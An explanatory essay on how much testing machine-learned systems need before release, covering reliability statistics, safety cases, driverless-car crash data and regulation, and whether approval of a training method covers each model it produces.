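# Certifying machine-learned systems one at a time or in advance, and what that means for how long they must be studied before release

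## What is being certified, and how much testing a claim needs

Certification is a third party's written assurance that something meets stated requirements. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition that covers products, processes and services. For machine-learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data, the choice of what to certify affects how much testing is needed. A regulator, a customer or the developer can test one finished system in the one place where people will use it, or approve a whole class in advance based on a general argument. The class could be every model that a certain training method produces, or every later version of a product. Testing each system separately takes time for every new system. Approving a class saves that time, but only if evidence about some members of the class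 also applies to the rest.

Suppose a developer trains a model to mark the urgent messages that patients send to a clinic. The clinic tries it on 30,000 messages from adult patients, doctors check each answer, and the model never marks an emergency as routine. The clinic starts using it. Within a year, the developer updates the model to handle spelling mistakes better, the clinic opens the service to parents writing about their children, and another clinic buys a smaller model that the developer trained by the same method. Which of these changes requires a new study?

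The 30,000 messages support a claim. A usable claim specifies the system, the setting, the failure, and how rarely that failure happens. The update changes the system. The parents don't change the model, but they change what it has to read. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system received in testing and those it receives in use. The sibling is a different system, and the other clinic's patients may differ too. Taken strictly, the original claim covers none of these situations. The old evidence may still carry over to another system or setting, but someone has to give a reason why.

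For ordinary software, reading the design can supply part of that reason. Programmers write the rules down, and an inspector can compare them with the specification and see which ones an update changed. A learning algorithm derives its rules from examples. Tambon and colleagues argue that a specification must therefore also cover the data and the learning process, and that most older certification standards do not fit such systems. The message sorter's specification, for example, might require it to mark every emergency as urgent. An inspector can learn from that requirement what the developer wanted, but not what the model will do with a message about a feverish baby.

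Large general-purpose models make this worse. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what such a model can do after training, by trying it out. Its behaviour can also change in kind with its size, its prompts or further training. They add that many applications run on a model that another company maintains and may change without notice, so the application's owner cannot freeze the version that passed.

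Still, the contrast with ordinary software is one of degree. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 30, but a program that handles two inputs correctly may fail on one that lies between them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, gave this lack of continuity as a main reason engineers cannot build a safety margin into software as they do into a structure. Their results on the limits of testing don't depend on who or what wrote the program, so they also apply to learned systems.

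### What an approval can attach to

An approval can cover at least five kinds of thing, and each needs something different to be true before evidence carries over.

- One model in one setting. The model has to stay the same, and its inputs have to keep coming in roughly the mix that the testers used. Even identical software fails at very different rates at different sites, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment into a figure for another.
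- A model family, such as several sizes or versions that share a design and most of their training data. The members have to be alike in whatever causes the failure in question. A sibling with the same average accuracy may make its mistakes on different messages.
- A training method. It has to produce acceptable models dependably, whatever data, model size and random starting point the developer picks within the stated limits.
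- A plan of future changes. The developer says beforehand which changes it will make, how it will test each one and which result would stop a release. Fresh testing still happens, and the tests in the plan have to be able to catch the harm that such a change could do.
- A developer. The approving body relies on an organisation's record, staff and procedures, so past conduct has to be a good guide to the next product, which may be quite unlike the earlier ones.

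Approving a method or a developer covers far more systems than approving one model, but it requires much more trust in things that nobody has tested directly. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of ASEMS, the UK Ministry of Defence's published procedures for managing safety, treats arguments from evidence about the product itself as generally more credible than appeals to the process behind it.

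### The arithmetic of testing from scratch

If nothing carries over, the tester has to start from zero. Suppose each trial is independent of the others and represents real use, and the system fails in a fraction p of cases. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs a run so long that a system as bad as p would get through it at most 5% of the time:

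(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p for small p.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its discussion in medicine back to 1975. If none of n patients in a trial suffers a certain side effect, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n. A count of zero also means little unless the investigators looked properly, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the search was, how many patients took part and for how long.

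To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the rule gives about 30,000 trials, which is the size of the clinic's test. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total, because the chance of seeing at most one failure drops to 5% only when np, the expected number of failures, reaches about 4.74.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials with no failure | Total trials with one failure |
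|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| Below 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |
| Below 1 in 1 billion per hour | about 3 billion hours | about 4.7 billion hours |

The tester should choose between these plans before starting. Someone who plans for 30,000 messages and extends the run to 47,000 only after a failure gives a bad system a second chance to pass. A system exactly at the 1-in-10,000 limit would then pass nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%. The two assumptions deserve as much attention as the number of messages. Thirty thousand messages from 300 patients are not 30,000 independent trials, and messages from adult patients don't represent what parents write about babies, however many are collected.

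*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a real case in which a utility company offered its regulator a statistical test of the software meant to shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The target was a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 demands, at 99% confidence. Meeting it takes 4,603 simulated demands with no failures, or 6,636 with one. The target was modest because the system had a simple backup that used no software, and the test was in addition to the ordinary licensing process.

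It was harder to decide what to do after a failure. The programmers would have to repair the fault, so the regulator would then be judging a slightly different program. One proposal was to treat the repaired program as new and repeat the same test. This gives no credit for earlier successes, but it also ignores the failure as evidence that the repaired program may be unreliable. If the regulator allows unlimited retests, any system will eventually pass. Littlewood and Wright instead counted the earlier record. Under their rule, a program that fails on the 1,000th demand must then complete 5,635 further demands without a failure, which is more than the original test required. A program that fails on the last demand of the test must complete only 2,033 more.

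Their rule assumes that the repair does not introduce a new fault, as they acknowledge. Old test results still count after an update only to the extent that this assumption holds. A programmer who corrects one line can at least identify what changed, but further training usually changes a great many of a model's internal numbers at once. The developer of the message sorter would therefore have to show that improving its spelling had not made it worse at recognising a stroke. Otherwise, the test on the 30,000 old messages is evidence only about the earlier model, which the clinic no longer uses.

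The last row of the table comes from aviation. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that all of an aircraft's systems together should cause fewer than one accident per 10 million hours. Since a large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once in a billion hours. This target is not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 1 in 10 chance of one such failure over 30 years, by a calculation that Littlewood and Strigini cite. But 3 billion hours of testing would take about 340,000 years with one unit, or 34 years with 10,000 units running day and night.

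### Why testing alone cannot support the strongest claims

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines the ways engineers might hope to avoid very long tests. It requires a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. At that rate, 10,000 units tested at once would take about 114 years on average to produce one failure. A test with reasonable protection against wrong verdicts has to wait for three failures, which would take about 342 years.

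As programmers remove faults, the failure rate falls, and a curve fitted to the falling rates might predict when the software becomes good enough. Butler and Finelli fitted such curves to six experimental programs. Even if the trend held throughout, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, because the remaining faults rarely cause failures.

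Another hope was redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But the independence also needs evidence. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail. Butler and Finelli note that if joint failures came once in 10 million hours, a tester could run the system for 100 years, most likely see none, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

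Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit using Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence revises. An observer who starts with no opinion and watches a system run for t₀ hours without failure should put the chance that it survives a further t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). For a further t₀ hours the chance is one half, so the observer must watch a billion hours without failure to give even odds on a billion more. Someone who wants even odds on a million hours after a test of only a thousand must have more or less believed in the million before the test. A very strong claim therefore rests mostly on what people had reason to believe before the test, and that belief has to come from other kinds of evidence.

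The other kinds of evidence have limits too. If all n earlier products of a development method met the target, and each is an independent trial with the same chance of success, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance that the next product meets it at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this optimistic, because products differ and nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. They asked how far success with an automatic landing system should count for a fly-by-wire control system. Mathematical proof can establish that a design has a certain property, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Combining a good development record with a long clean test justifies more confidence than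 either alone, though by their reckoning the gain is nowhere near large enough to close the gap.

Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected the fixed ceilings that people had read into this work, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. How much anyone can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. Butler and Finelli had themselves found an exception. If a system handles one input a day and a tester can run an input in a tenth of a second, the million-year test shrinks to about 16 months. Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests more practical, but Littlewood and Strigini observe that the doubt then moves to the test set-up, particularly to whatever decides if an answer was right. For the message sorter, the doctors decide, so even if a generator produced ten million messages overnight,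 they would still have to say which ones described emergencies.

The remaining approach is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s never credited safety-critical software with a failure rate lower than 1 in 10,000 demands, and plants relied on separate safety systems to reduce the risk further. Another way is to accept a weaker requirement early in a system's working life. Littlewood and Strigini regard that as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and prefer it to claiming more than the technical evidence supports.

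### Safety cases and what reopens them

When a claim rests on several kinds of evidence, someone has to explain how they fit together, usually in a document called a safety case. The UK defence standard that ASEMS follows defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". The UK AI Safety Institute adopted this wording almost unchanged, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used it in its sketches of how a company might argue for releasing a model capable of sabotage.

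By this definition, a safety case covers one use in one setting, and extending it to more requires further argument. ASEMS lets a single report cover several minor variants of a system, with an appendix for each. It also lets a project use another authority's data in place of some of its own tests if the project can justify doing so. The sibling model might be covered in the same report if the developer could show that the differences are minor.

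A safety case also has to stay true after approval, so it can list re-evaluation triggers, which are changes or events that require a new assessment. The ASEMS list includes modifications that affect safety, new activities, a changed operating environment or role, information from accidents, and use beyond the original design intent. The clinic's decision to admit parents would meet at least one of these conditions, even though the model stays the same. The spelling update would count if it affects safety, which the clinic can hardly know without some testing. If the sorter runs on an outside supplier's model, the clinic would also need the supplier to announce its changes so that the clinic knows when to reassess.

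## Driverless cars: how many miles are enough, and which changes call for more

Driverless cars have an advantage over most machine-learned systems because people already do the same job and governments count their crashes. A developer can therefore test a specific claim, such as that its cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, by driving them. But deaths are very rare per mile, and the developer keeps changing the software and adding cities while it gathers the evidence.

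### The RAND calculation

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 crashes killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, far too few to draw conclusions about deaths.

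The shortest possible test is one in which nobody dies. For 95% confidence, the 3/p rule with p set to the human death rate per mile gives its length:

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

Driving that far without a death shows only that the death rate is probably no higher than the human one. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes far longer, because the tester has to observe enough deaths for chance variation to average out. That takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so testing claims about them takes less driving.

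| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show the rate is 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

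The closer the cars' death rate is to that of human drivers, the more miles it takes to show a difference. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. The human rate also changes, and has fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. They recommended simulation, pilot schemes and regulations that authorities would revise as evidence came in.

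Fleets have grown since then. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, now drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to a company statement in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 8.8 billion would take more than 40 years.

But test miles can be counted together only if they all come from the same system, used in the same way. Lorenzo Strigini, whose earlier work set limits on what testing can show, states this assumption in a mailing-list message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). A developer is unlikely to leave its software unchanged for 16 months. If a test car kills someone, the developer has to redesign it, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the redesign could make the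 earlier data obsolete.

Zhao and colleagues also consider a reason to keep counting the miles driven before an update. Many driverless cars have a separate, simpler safety system that can stop the car without machine learning. If that system prevents most crashes and stays unchanged, the overall crash rate might stay about the same as the learned part changes. But an update to the learned part changes which emergencies the safety system has to handle, and the system may handle the new ones less well. They therefore accept a constant crash rate only as a first approximation.

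Developers also record disengagements, occasions when control passes to the human test driver. These happen often enough to show a trend, and Zhao and colleagues forecast them by fitting statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's figures. They recommend using such forecasts to plan tests but not to judge safety. Fewer disengagements don't necessarily mean a safer car, because test drivers may trust the software more as it improves and react less readily.

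### How earlier evidence shortens the test

The RAND calculation leaves out anything engineers knew before the cars went on the road. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a probability for every possible death rate, and nobody can justify so much detail. When the data contain few or no deaths, the details the tester made up can determine the result.

Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less from the tester. The tester states the probability, θ, that the car met its engineering goal before road testing began. In their example the goal, ε, is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The tester also sets a lower limit on the death rate of one death in 10¹⁵ miles, since even perfect software cannot prevent every burst tyre. Many probability distributions fit these statements, and the method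 uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

If nobody dies in the test, the worst case contains only two possible cars. With probability θ the car only just meets its goal, at ε. Otherwise its death rate lies just above the human rate, p, where it fails the claim but is hardest to expose by driving. The chance of completing n miles without a death is about e^(−εn) for the good car and e^(−pn) for the bad one. Bayes' theorem then gives the distance needed for confidence c:

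n = ln[ c/(1 − c) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (p − ε)

Suppose a tester wants 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. The RAND test requires 275 million miles without a death, whatever the tester believed beforehand. If prior beliefs count, a tester who is already 95% sure that the car meets the goal doesn't need to drive it at all. One who is 90% sure needs 69 million miles, because ln(19 × 0.111) is about 0.75. At even odds the requirement is 273 million, almost the same as RAND's, and a tester who is only 10% sure needs 476 million, which is more than RAND's.

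Here "95% confidence" refers to how sure the tester is of the claim after the test, whereas in the RAND figure it refers to a limit on how often a bad car would pass.

Saving about 200 million miles depends on justifying a 90% belief that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that part of the justification could come from simulation and from checks on the simple safety systems, which engineers can verify by conventional means. They note that nobody can yet prove the learned parts correct in this way.

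If the belief is wrong, the test offers little protection. A car as dangerous as the average human driver has a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death. If the evidence justified only a 10% belief, the same result should leave the tester 19% confident, not 95%. The method makes conservative assumptions about whatever the tester did not specify, but it takes θ as given. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) also warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that naive attempts at a conservative assessment can be over-optimistic.

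If a death occurs during the test, then by the same theorem the tester with the 90% belief would need about 1.6 billion miles in total, against about 435 million for the classical test with one death allowed. In the worst case, a car that meets its goal is almost perfect, so a death is strong evidence that the car being tested does not meet it.

A tester can also use beliefs of this kind to carry confidence from one software version to the next, but the guaranteed confidence falls with each update. Suppose a tester is 95% sure that the current version meets the claim and 97% sure that an update has not made it worse. The tester can then be at least 92% sure that the new version meets the claim. After ten such updates with no further testing, that minimum falls to 65%.

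### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, covered 56.7 million miles.

Waymo's total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but Waymo did not carry out the RAND test. Its miles come from many software versions and only from surface streets, and it publishes a comparison of crash rates without reporting deaths separately.

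Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, using the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Because some districts are more dangerous than others, Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the areas where its taxis drive most.

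The crash counts below follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are approximate and treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85 to 99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77 to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79 to 85%) |

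These differences are too large to be explained by chance. The benchmark is a more likely source of error. Waymo raises the human injury figure because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the other two outcomes for underreporting, which probably makes its cars look worse by comparison.

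The benefit varies greatly by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they were in 15. They were in 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, against an expected 93, and 9 with cyclists, against an expected 65. The reduction was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, and these now make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. There were 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against an expected 13, but that difference is not statistically significant.

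Waymo acknowledges that deaths are still too rare to judge its cars' fatality rate. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would have died over the distance its cars have driven. For now, the company offers indirect evidence from simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

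Serious injuries are also too rare to judge in a single new city. CleanTechnica quotes Waymo as saying that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the miles Waymo drove in Atlanta, while Waymo had none. A driver no safer than average would also have had none about 30% of the time. In later figures the expected number is about two, so such a driver would still have had none around 15% of the time.

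The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, notes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that companies must report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other firms do not, so nobody outside those firms can calculate their crash rates.

### New software, new cities and pooled miles

Waymo approves each release by other means and describes these statistics as a later check on that decision. Before each release it tests the new combination of software and hardware against acceptance criteria, using several methods that cover the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the way the company operates it. In tests of collision avoidance, it compares the software with a model of a sober human driver whose eyes are on the danger. A safety case then sets out why the remaining risk is reasonable, and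 includes an independent analysis of whether the approval process is appropriate.

Every new configuration therefore goes through the assessment again. Waymo argues that confidence in the process carries over, because good results on the road make it more likely that the same process will give similar results in new areas. Its account includes no minimum number of miles for a new release or city.

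The record in the first five cities gives this argument some support. Human injury crash rates differ by a factor of more than three between Phoenix and San Francisco, but Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five cities. Under the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to successive products, five successes out of five would give a sixth city a six in seven chance of success. That estimate assumes the next city resembles the others, but none of the five has much snow, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. Snow and freeways may lie outside a system's operational design domain, the conditions in which the developer or regulator has approved it to work. Extending that domain creates a new claim, for which the earlier miles provide little evidence.

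Adding all the miles together can hide such differences. The pooled reduction in injury crashes is 82%, but it is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Waymo publishes results by city but not by software version, so the pooled rate could hide a version that was worse than the one before. More generally, Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete.

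Waymo replies that splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group for useful statistics, and that its recent miles far outnumber the old ones. It adds that researchers commonly pool data, for instance by combining data on automatic braking systems from several manufacturers. It sees the pooled figures as a way to judge whether its service has made roads safer than they would be with human drivers, and its release process as the way to judge whether the next release is safe.

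That distinction is fair, but it means that hundreds of millions of miles offer limited evidence about the newest version. Waymo reported 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in its first 71.1 million miles and 46 in the next 200 million, so the rate fell by about half. Better software may explain the drop, but so may a different mix of cities or a change in counting methods. If the average can fall by half without anyone outside the company knowing why, a bad release could also go unnoticed for some time.

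The time needed to detect that a new release is more dangerous depends on the type of crash. To have roughly an 80% chance of detecting that a release has doubled the crash rate, Waymo must drive far enough to expect about nine crashes at the old rate. That takes about 31 million miles for airbag crashes and about 800 million miles for crashes with serious injuries. If the whole fleet uses the new release, it would take eight weeks to drive the first distance and nearly four years to drive the second. Minor crashes can therefore serve as an early warning, but only if a fault that causes serious crashes also causes more minor ones.

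Waiting can also cause harm. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This supports releasing a safer car early, but someone still has to show that the car is safer.

### What regulators approve and what they monitor

In many countries a new car model needs type approval. An authority examines the design, and the manufacturer can then sell any number of vehicles built to that design. This works well for brakes and headlights, which engineers can test against fixed limits. For automated driving, regulators have added an audit of the manufacturer's organisation and monitoring after sale.

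The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that issue type approvals and recognise each other's. Members of a separate agreement, including the United States, must write Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into their own law.

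Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to do so. An official told the news agency AFP that a few manufacturers were ready to start, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

The rules divide the work in this way:

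- The manufacturer runs a safety management system, meaning the staff, procedures and responsibilities through which it finds and controls risks. The authority audits it.
- The manufacturer tests the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and presents the results in a safety case. The authority assesses the case before it approves the vehicle type.
- After sale, the manufacturer monitors the vehicles and reports safety problems to the authority.

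Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on these three elements than on strict test methods with pass or fail limits, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, also notes that the rules set no single performance threshold. They therefore require no specific number of miles. An approval under Regulation No. 185 applies to a vehicle type, but much of the confidence behind it comes from judging the developer.

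The regulation requires a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, while Waymo compares its crash rate with that of all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. A car could crash less often than the average driver and still be less safe than a careful one. Waymo's large margin over the average makes this less likely, but nobody has good mileage figures for careful drivers alone, so its crash data cannot show whether its cars meet the regulation's standard.

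Mutual recognition lets one country's approval count in another, which avoids repeated assessments. It also applies one authority's judgement to roads that authority may know little about. Under draft guidance on the regulation, manufacturers should explain how they account for national differences when deciding what a careful driver would do, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules.

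The European Union already has similar requirements for automated driving, including an audited safety management system and reports on vehicles in use. It has also approached wider approval through one narrow use, cars that park themselves at very low speed in parking areas. The European Commission set additional safety and testing requirements for this use before allowing such cars to be approved in unlimited numbers.

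In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the global rules have no legal effect until the government adopts them. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a member country that decides it cannot adopt them must give its reasons in writing. NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance and accepting public comments until July 2027. It has also asked for permission to keep collecting crash reports in a shorter form.

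Regulators have not yet agreed which software changes should require a new approval. GlobalAutoRegs lists system updates and the thresholds for them among the subjects for the next phase of the UN work. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how a manufacturer develops, tests and changes its AI models, so that authorities would not have to reapprove a model after each update. Regulators of medical software already approve some changes in advance. The Dutch proposal would save a lot of time, but its safety would depend on whether the manufacturer's own tests could catch a harmful update.

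Britain has raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the car, so that several car models could share one assessment. Its paper warns that suppliers might withhold information from carmakers and that legal responsibility could become unclear, and proposes continuing to test in the actual vehicles. Japan is concerned about cars in which a single AI model does everything from recognising objects to choosing a manoeuvre. Investigators may be unable to find out why such a car crashed. The design may also lack the simple, separately checked safety system that Zhao and colleagues used to justify a strong prior belief, unless the developer adds one.

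Monitoring could give faster answers if regulators used near misses as well as crashes. Research that the European Commission presented to the UN group tested two measures of near misses on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better one, the distance to the vehicle ahead, ranked a crash as more dangerous than normal driving about 88% of the time. Near misses happen much more often than crashes, so a change in their rate would show up after fewer miles. Regulators would still need evidence that the measure predicts crashes as well when software is driving as when people are. The UN group that will take up these proposals first meets on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

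## One training method, many models: does approval of the method cover each model?

Under the Dutch proposal, authorities would audit how a carmaker trains its AI models so that they need not reapprove each update. This assumes that a sound training method reliably produces sound models. *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, sets out what would justify that kind of confidence. Hubinger had very capable future systems in mind, but his scheme works for any trained model. Other researchers have tested the assumption more directly by running the same training many times and comparing the resulting models.

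### Training stories

Hubinger calls the argument a training story. It is an account of how training will go and what kind of model will come out of it, and it has two halves:

- The training goal describes the model the developer wants, including roughly how it should work inside, and explains why any model of that description would be safe and do the job well.
- The training rationale explains why training will produce such a model. It lists the constraints that any result must satisfy, such as fitting the training data, and the reasons to expect training to favour the wanted model over others that satisfy the same constraints.

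For the clinic's message sorter, the goal might be a model that works out from a patient's account what could be wrong and how fast it could get worse, much as a nurse would. It should handle a message about a feverish baby even if its training messages included none. The main constraint is that the model must match the doctors' labels on the training messages. The developer might argue that medical reasoning is the simplest rule that matches all those labels, and that training tends to find simple rules. If every step holds, the developer has a reason to trust the smaller sibling model before anyone tests it, because the argument is only about the training.

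Every step has to hold, though. A sorter that reacts to alarming words such as "chest pain" might match the doctors' labels almost as well, but it would miss a stroke that a patient describes in everyday language. Whether training produces the nurse-like rule or the word-spotting rule depends on the method's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Hubinger thinks detailed arguments about inductive bias are hard to make in advance. A developer who relies on them alone also has no way to notice during training that the wrong model is emerging.

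Hubinger therefore discusses checks to add along the way. Developers could use tools to inspect a model's internal workings, or look for a simpler property that the dangerous behaviour requires. They could also ask how badly the result would miss the goal if one assumption were slightly wrong. These checks make a training story more believable, but those on a model's internals apply only to that model. A developer who relies on them has to repeat them for the next model, so approval no longer rests on the method alone.

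### The same training, a hundred times

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned (further trained) 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google had released the year before, in the same way to judge whether one sentence follows from another. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies differed only in the random starting values of the layer that produces the final answer and in the random grouping of the training examples.

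The copies had nearly the same accuracy on the standard test, between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs that require attention to grammar. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on pairs of this kind ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. An inspector who approved the method after examining one of the better copies would also have approved a copy that got every such pair wrong.

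One group of copies used the grammar of the sentences, while the other mostly checked whether the same words appeared in both, and the two groups scored about equally on the standard test. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* also describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that the same division appears in the models' internal numbers. Blending the numbers of two copies from the same group gives another working model, but blending across the groups does not. An inspector might therefore be able to tell which group a new copy belongs to without a special test, once somebody has discovered the two groups and worked out which is the bad one.

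D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. A training method is underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but behave differently elsewhere. In several fields, they trained models repeatedly, changing only the random seed, confirmed that the models performed equally well on the ordinary test, and then compared them on a stress test that simulated a change in conditions.

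D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image-recognition network. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied more on photographs that had lost contrast or become blocky. They also trained models to find diabetic eye disease in pictures of the retina. These models agreed closely on pictures from the camera types in the training data, but their accuracy varied more on a camera type that the training data had left out. A clinic that buys a new camera could therefore get a good or a bad result depending on a random number used in training. D'Amour and colleagues recommended stress tests designed for the intended use, because the ordinary test cannot distinguish between the models.

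Some of the measured variation between copies is luck, because two models with the same true error rate will still score differently on a small test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this luck from real differences. It fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise sentences that mean the same thing, and measured the standard deviation of the error rate, which shows how far a typical copy lies from the average.

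| Model | Spread on the test set | Estimated true spread |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, base size | 0.80 percentage points | 0.21 |
| BERT, large size | 2.24 percentage points | 2.08 |

Most of the apparent variation among copies of the smaller model was luck. Picking the best 15% of copies on one test gained only 0.09 percentage points on another. For the larger model, nearly all of the variation was real. The two models belong to one family and were trained on the same task, yet it would have been wrong to assume that fine-tuning was dependable at the larger size because it was dependable at the smaller one. The same concern applies to the clinic's sibling model, which differs from the original in size.

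These experiments used models that are small by today's standards, and current systems have no trouble with the doctor and lawyer examples. Training a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time) costs too much for anyone to do it 100 times to see how the copies differ. Recent evidence about large models therefore comes mostly from repeated fine-tuning and from comparisons between released products.

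### When ordinary accuracy does carry over

A model's score on familiar data can help predict how well it will do elsewhere, though the seed experiments might suggest otherwise. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on familiar data and on data from changed conditions, and found that the models that did better on the first also did better on the second. The relation held for everyday photographs, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras, and across network designs, training settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training. It was also tighter than existing theory predicted.

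Models often lose accuracy in new conditions. But if earlier models' accuracy in the new setting falls close to a line when plotted against their accuracy on familiar data, a tester can measure a new model on familiar data and roughly estimate how it will do in the new setting. This is useful for approval because the laborious measurements in that setting come from earlier models, so evidence from the class does carry over to its next member here.

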